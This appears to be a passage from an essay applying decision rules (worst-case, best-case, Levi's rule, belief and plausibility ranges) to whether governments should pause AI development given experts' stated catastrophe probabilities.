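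Ignorance about the precaution matters too. Limits in one country might move AI development to less careful companies elsewhere, so suppose that the precaution could raise the risk by a tenth instead of cutting it by a fifth. At a risk of 90%, the worst expected loss from acting is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.04

compared with 0.9 from doing nothing. The worst-case rule now opposes the precaution. Similarly, the cautious choice for Hill's doctor is probably to withhold the invasive treatment, even though the patient may have the disease. Ignorance about AI risk therefore supports a pause only if people have good enough reason to think that a pause wouldn't make things worse.

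A better argument for caution is that a government can lift a pause but can't reverse extinction. The argument works under the expected utility rule, as the example of pausing for research shows, and doesn't require assuming the worst. It is weaker if the pause lets other countries take a lead that is hard to reverse.

### Two more questions for experts

Lohn's two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, would take little effort to ask, and the answers could change how a government responds to a stated 50%. Suppose one expert says there is strong evidence on both sides, which fits a triplet of [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Her Belief and Plausibility are both 50%, so the rules all favour taking the precaution that costs 0.05. Another expert says there is hardly any evidence on either side, which fits [0.05, 0.05, 0.9]. If we treat her Belief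 of 5% and Plausibility of 95% as the ends of a range, which is reasonable for a single expert, the worst-case rule favours the precaution, the best-case rule opposes it and Levi's rule permits either choice. The government then has to decide how cautious to be, which is a political judgement that the expert can't make for it.

Lohn warns that policymakers should be as sceptical of these answers as of the probabilities. The answers also leave out whether the missing evidence could arrive in time and how much a precaution would reduce the risk. A minister could ask the second expert how far her 50% might move in the next year and what result would move it. If she says that a planned experiment could take her to 5% or 95%, the government has a reason to fund it and, if necessary, to pause development until the results come in. If she expects to stay at 50% until it is too late to act, the government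 has to decide on the evidence it already has.
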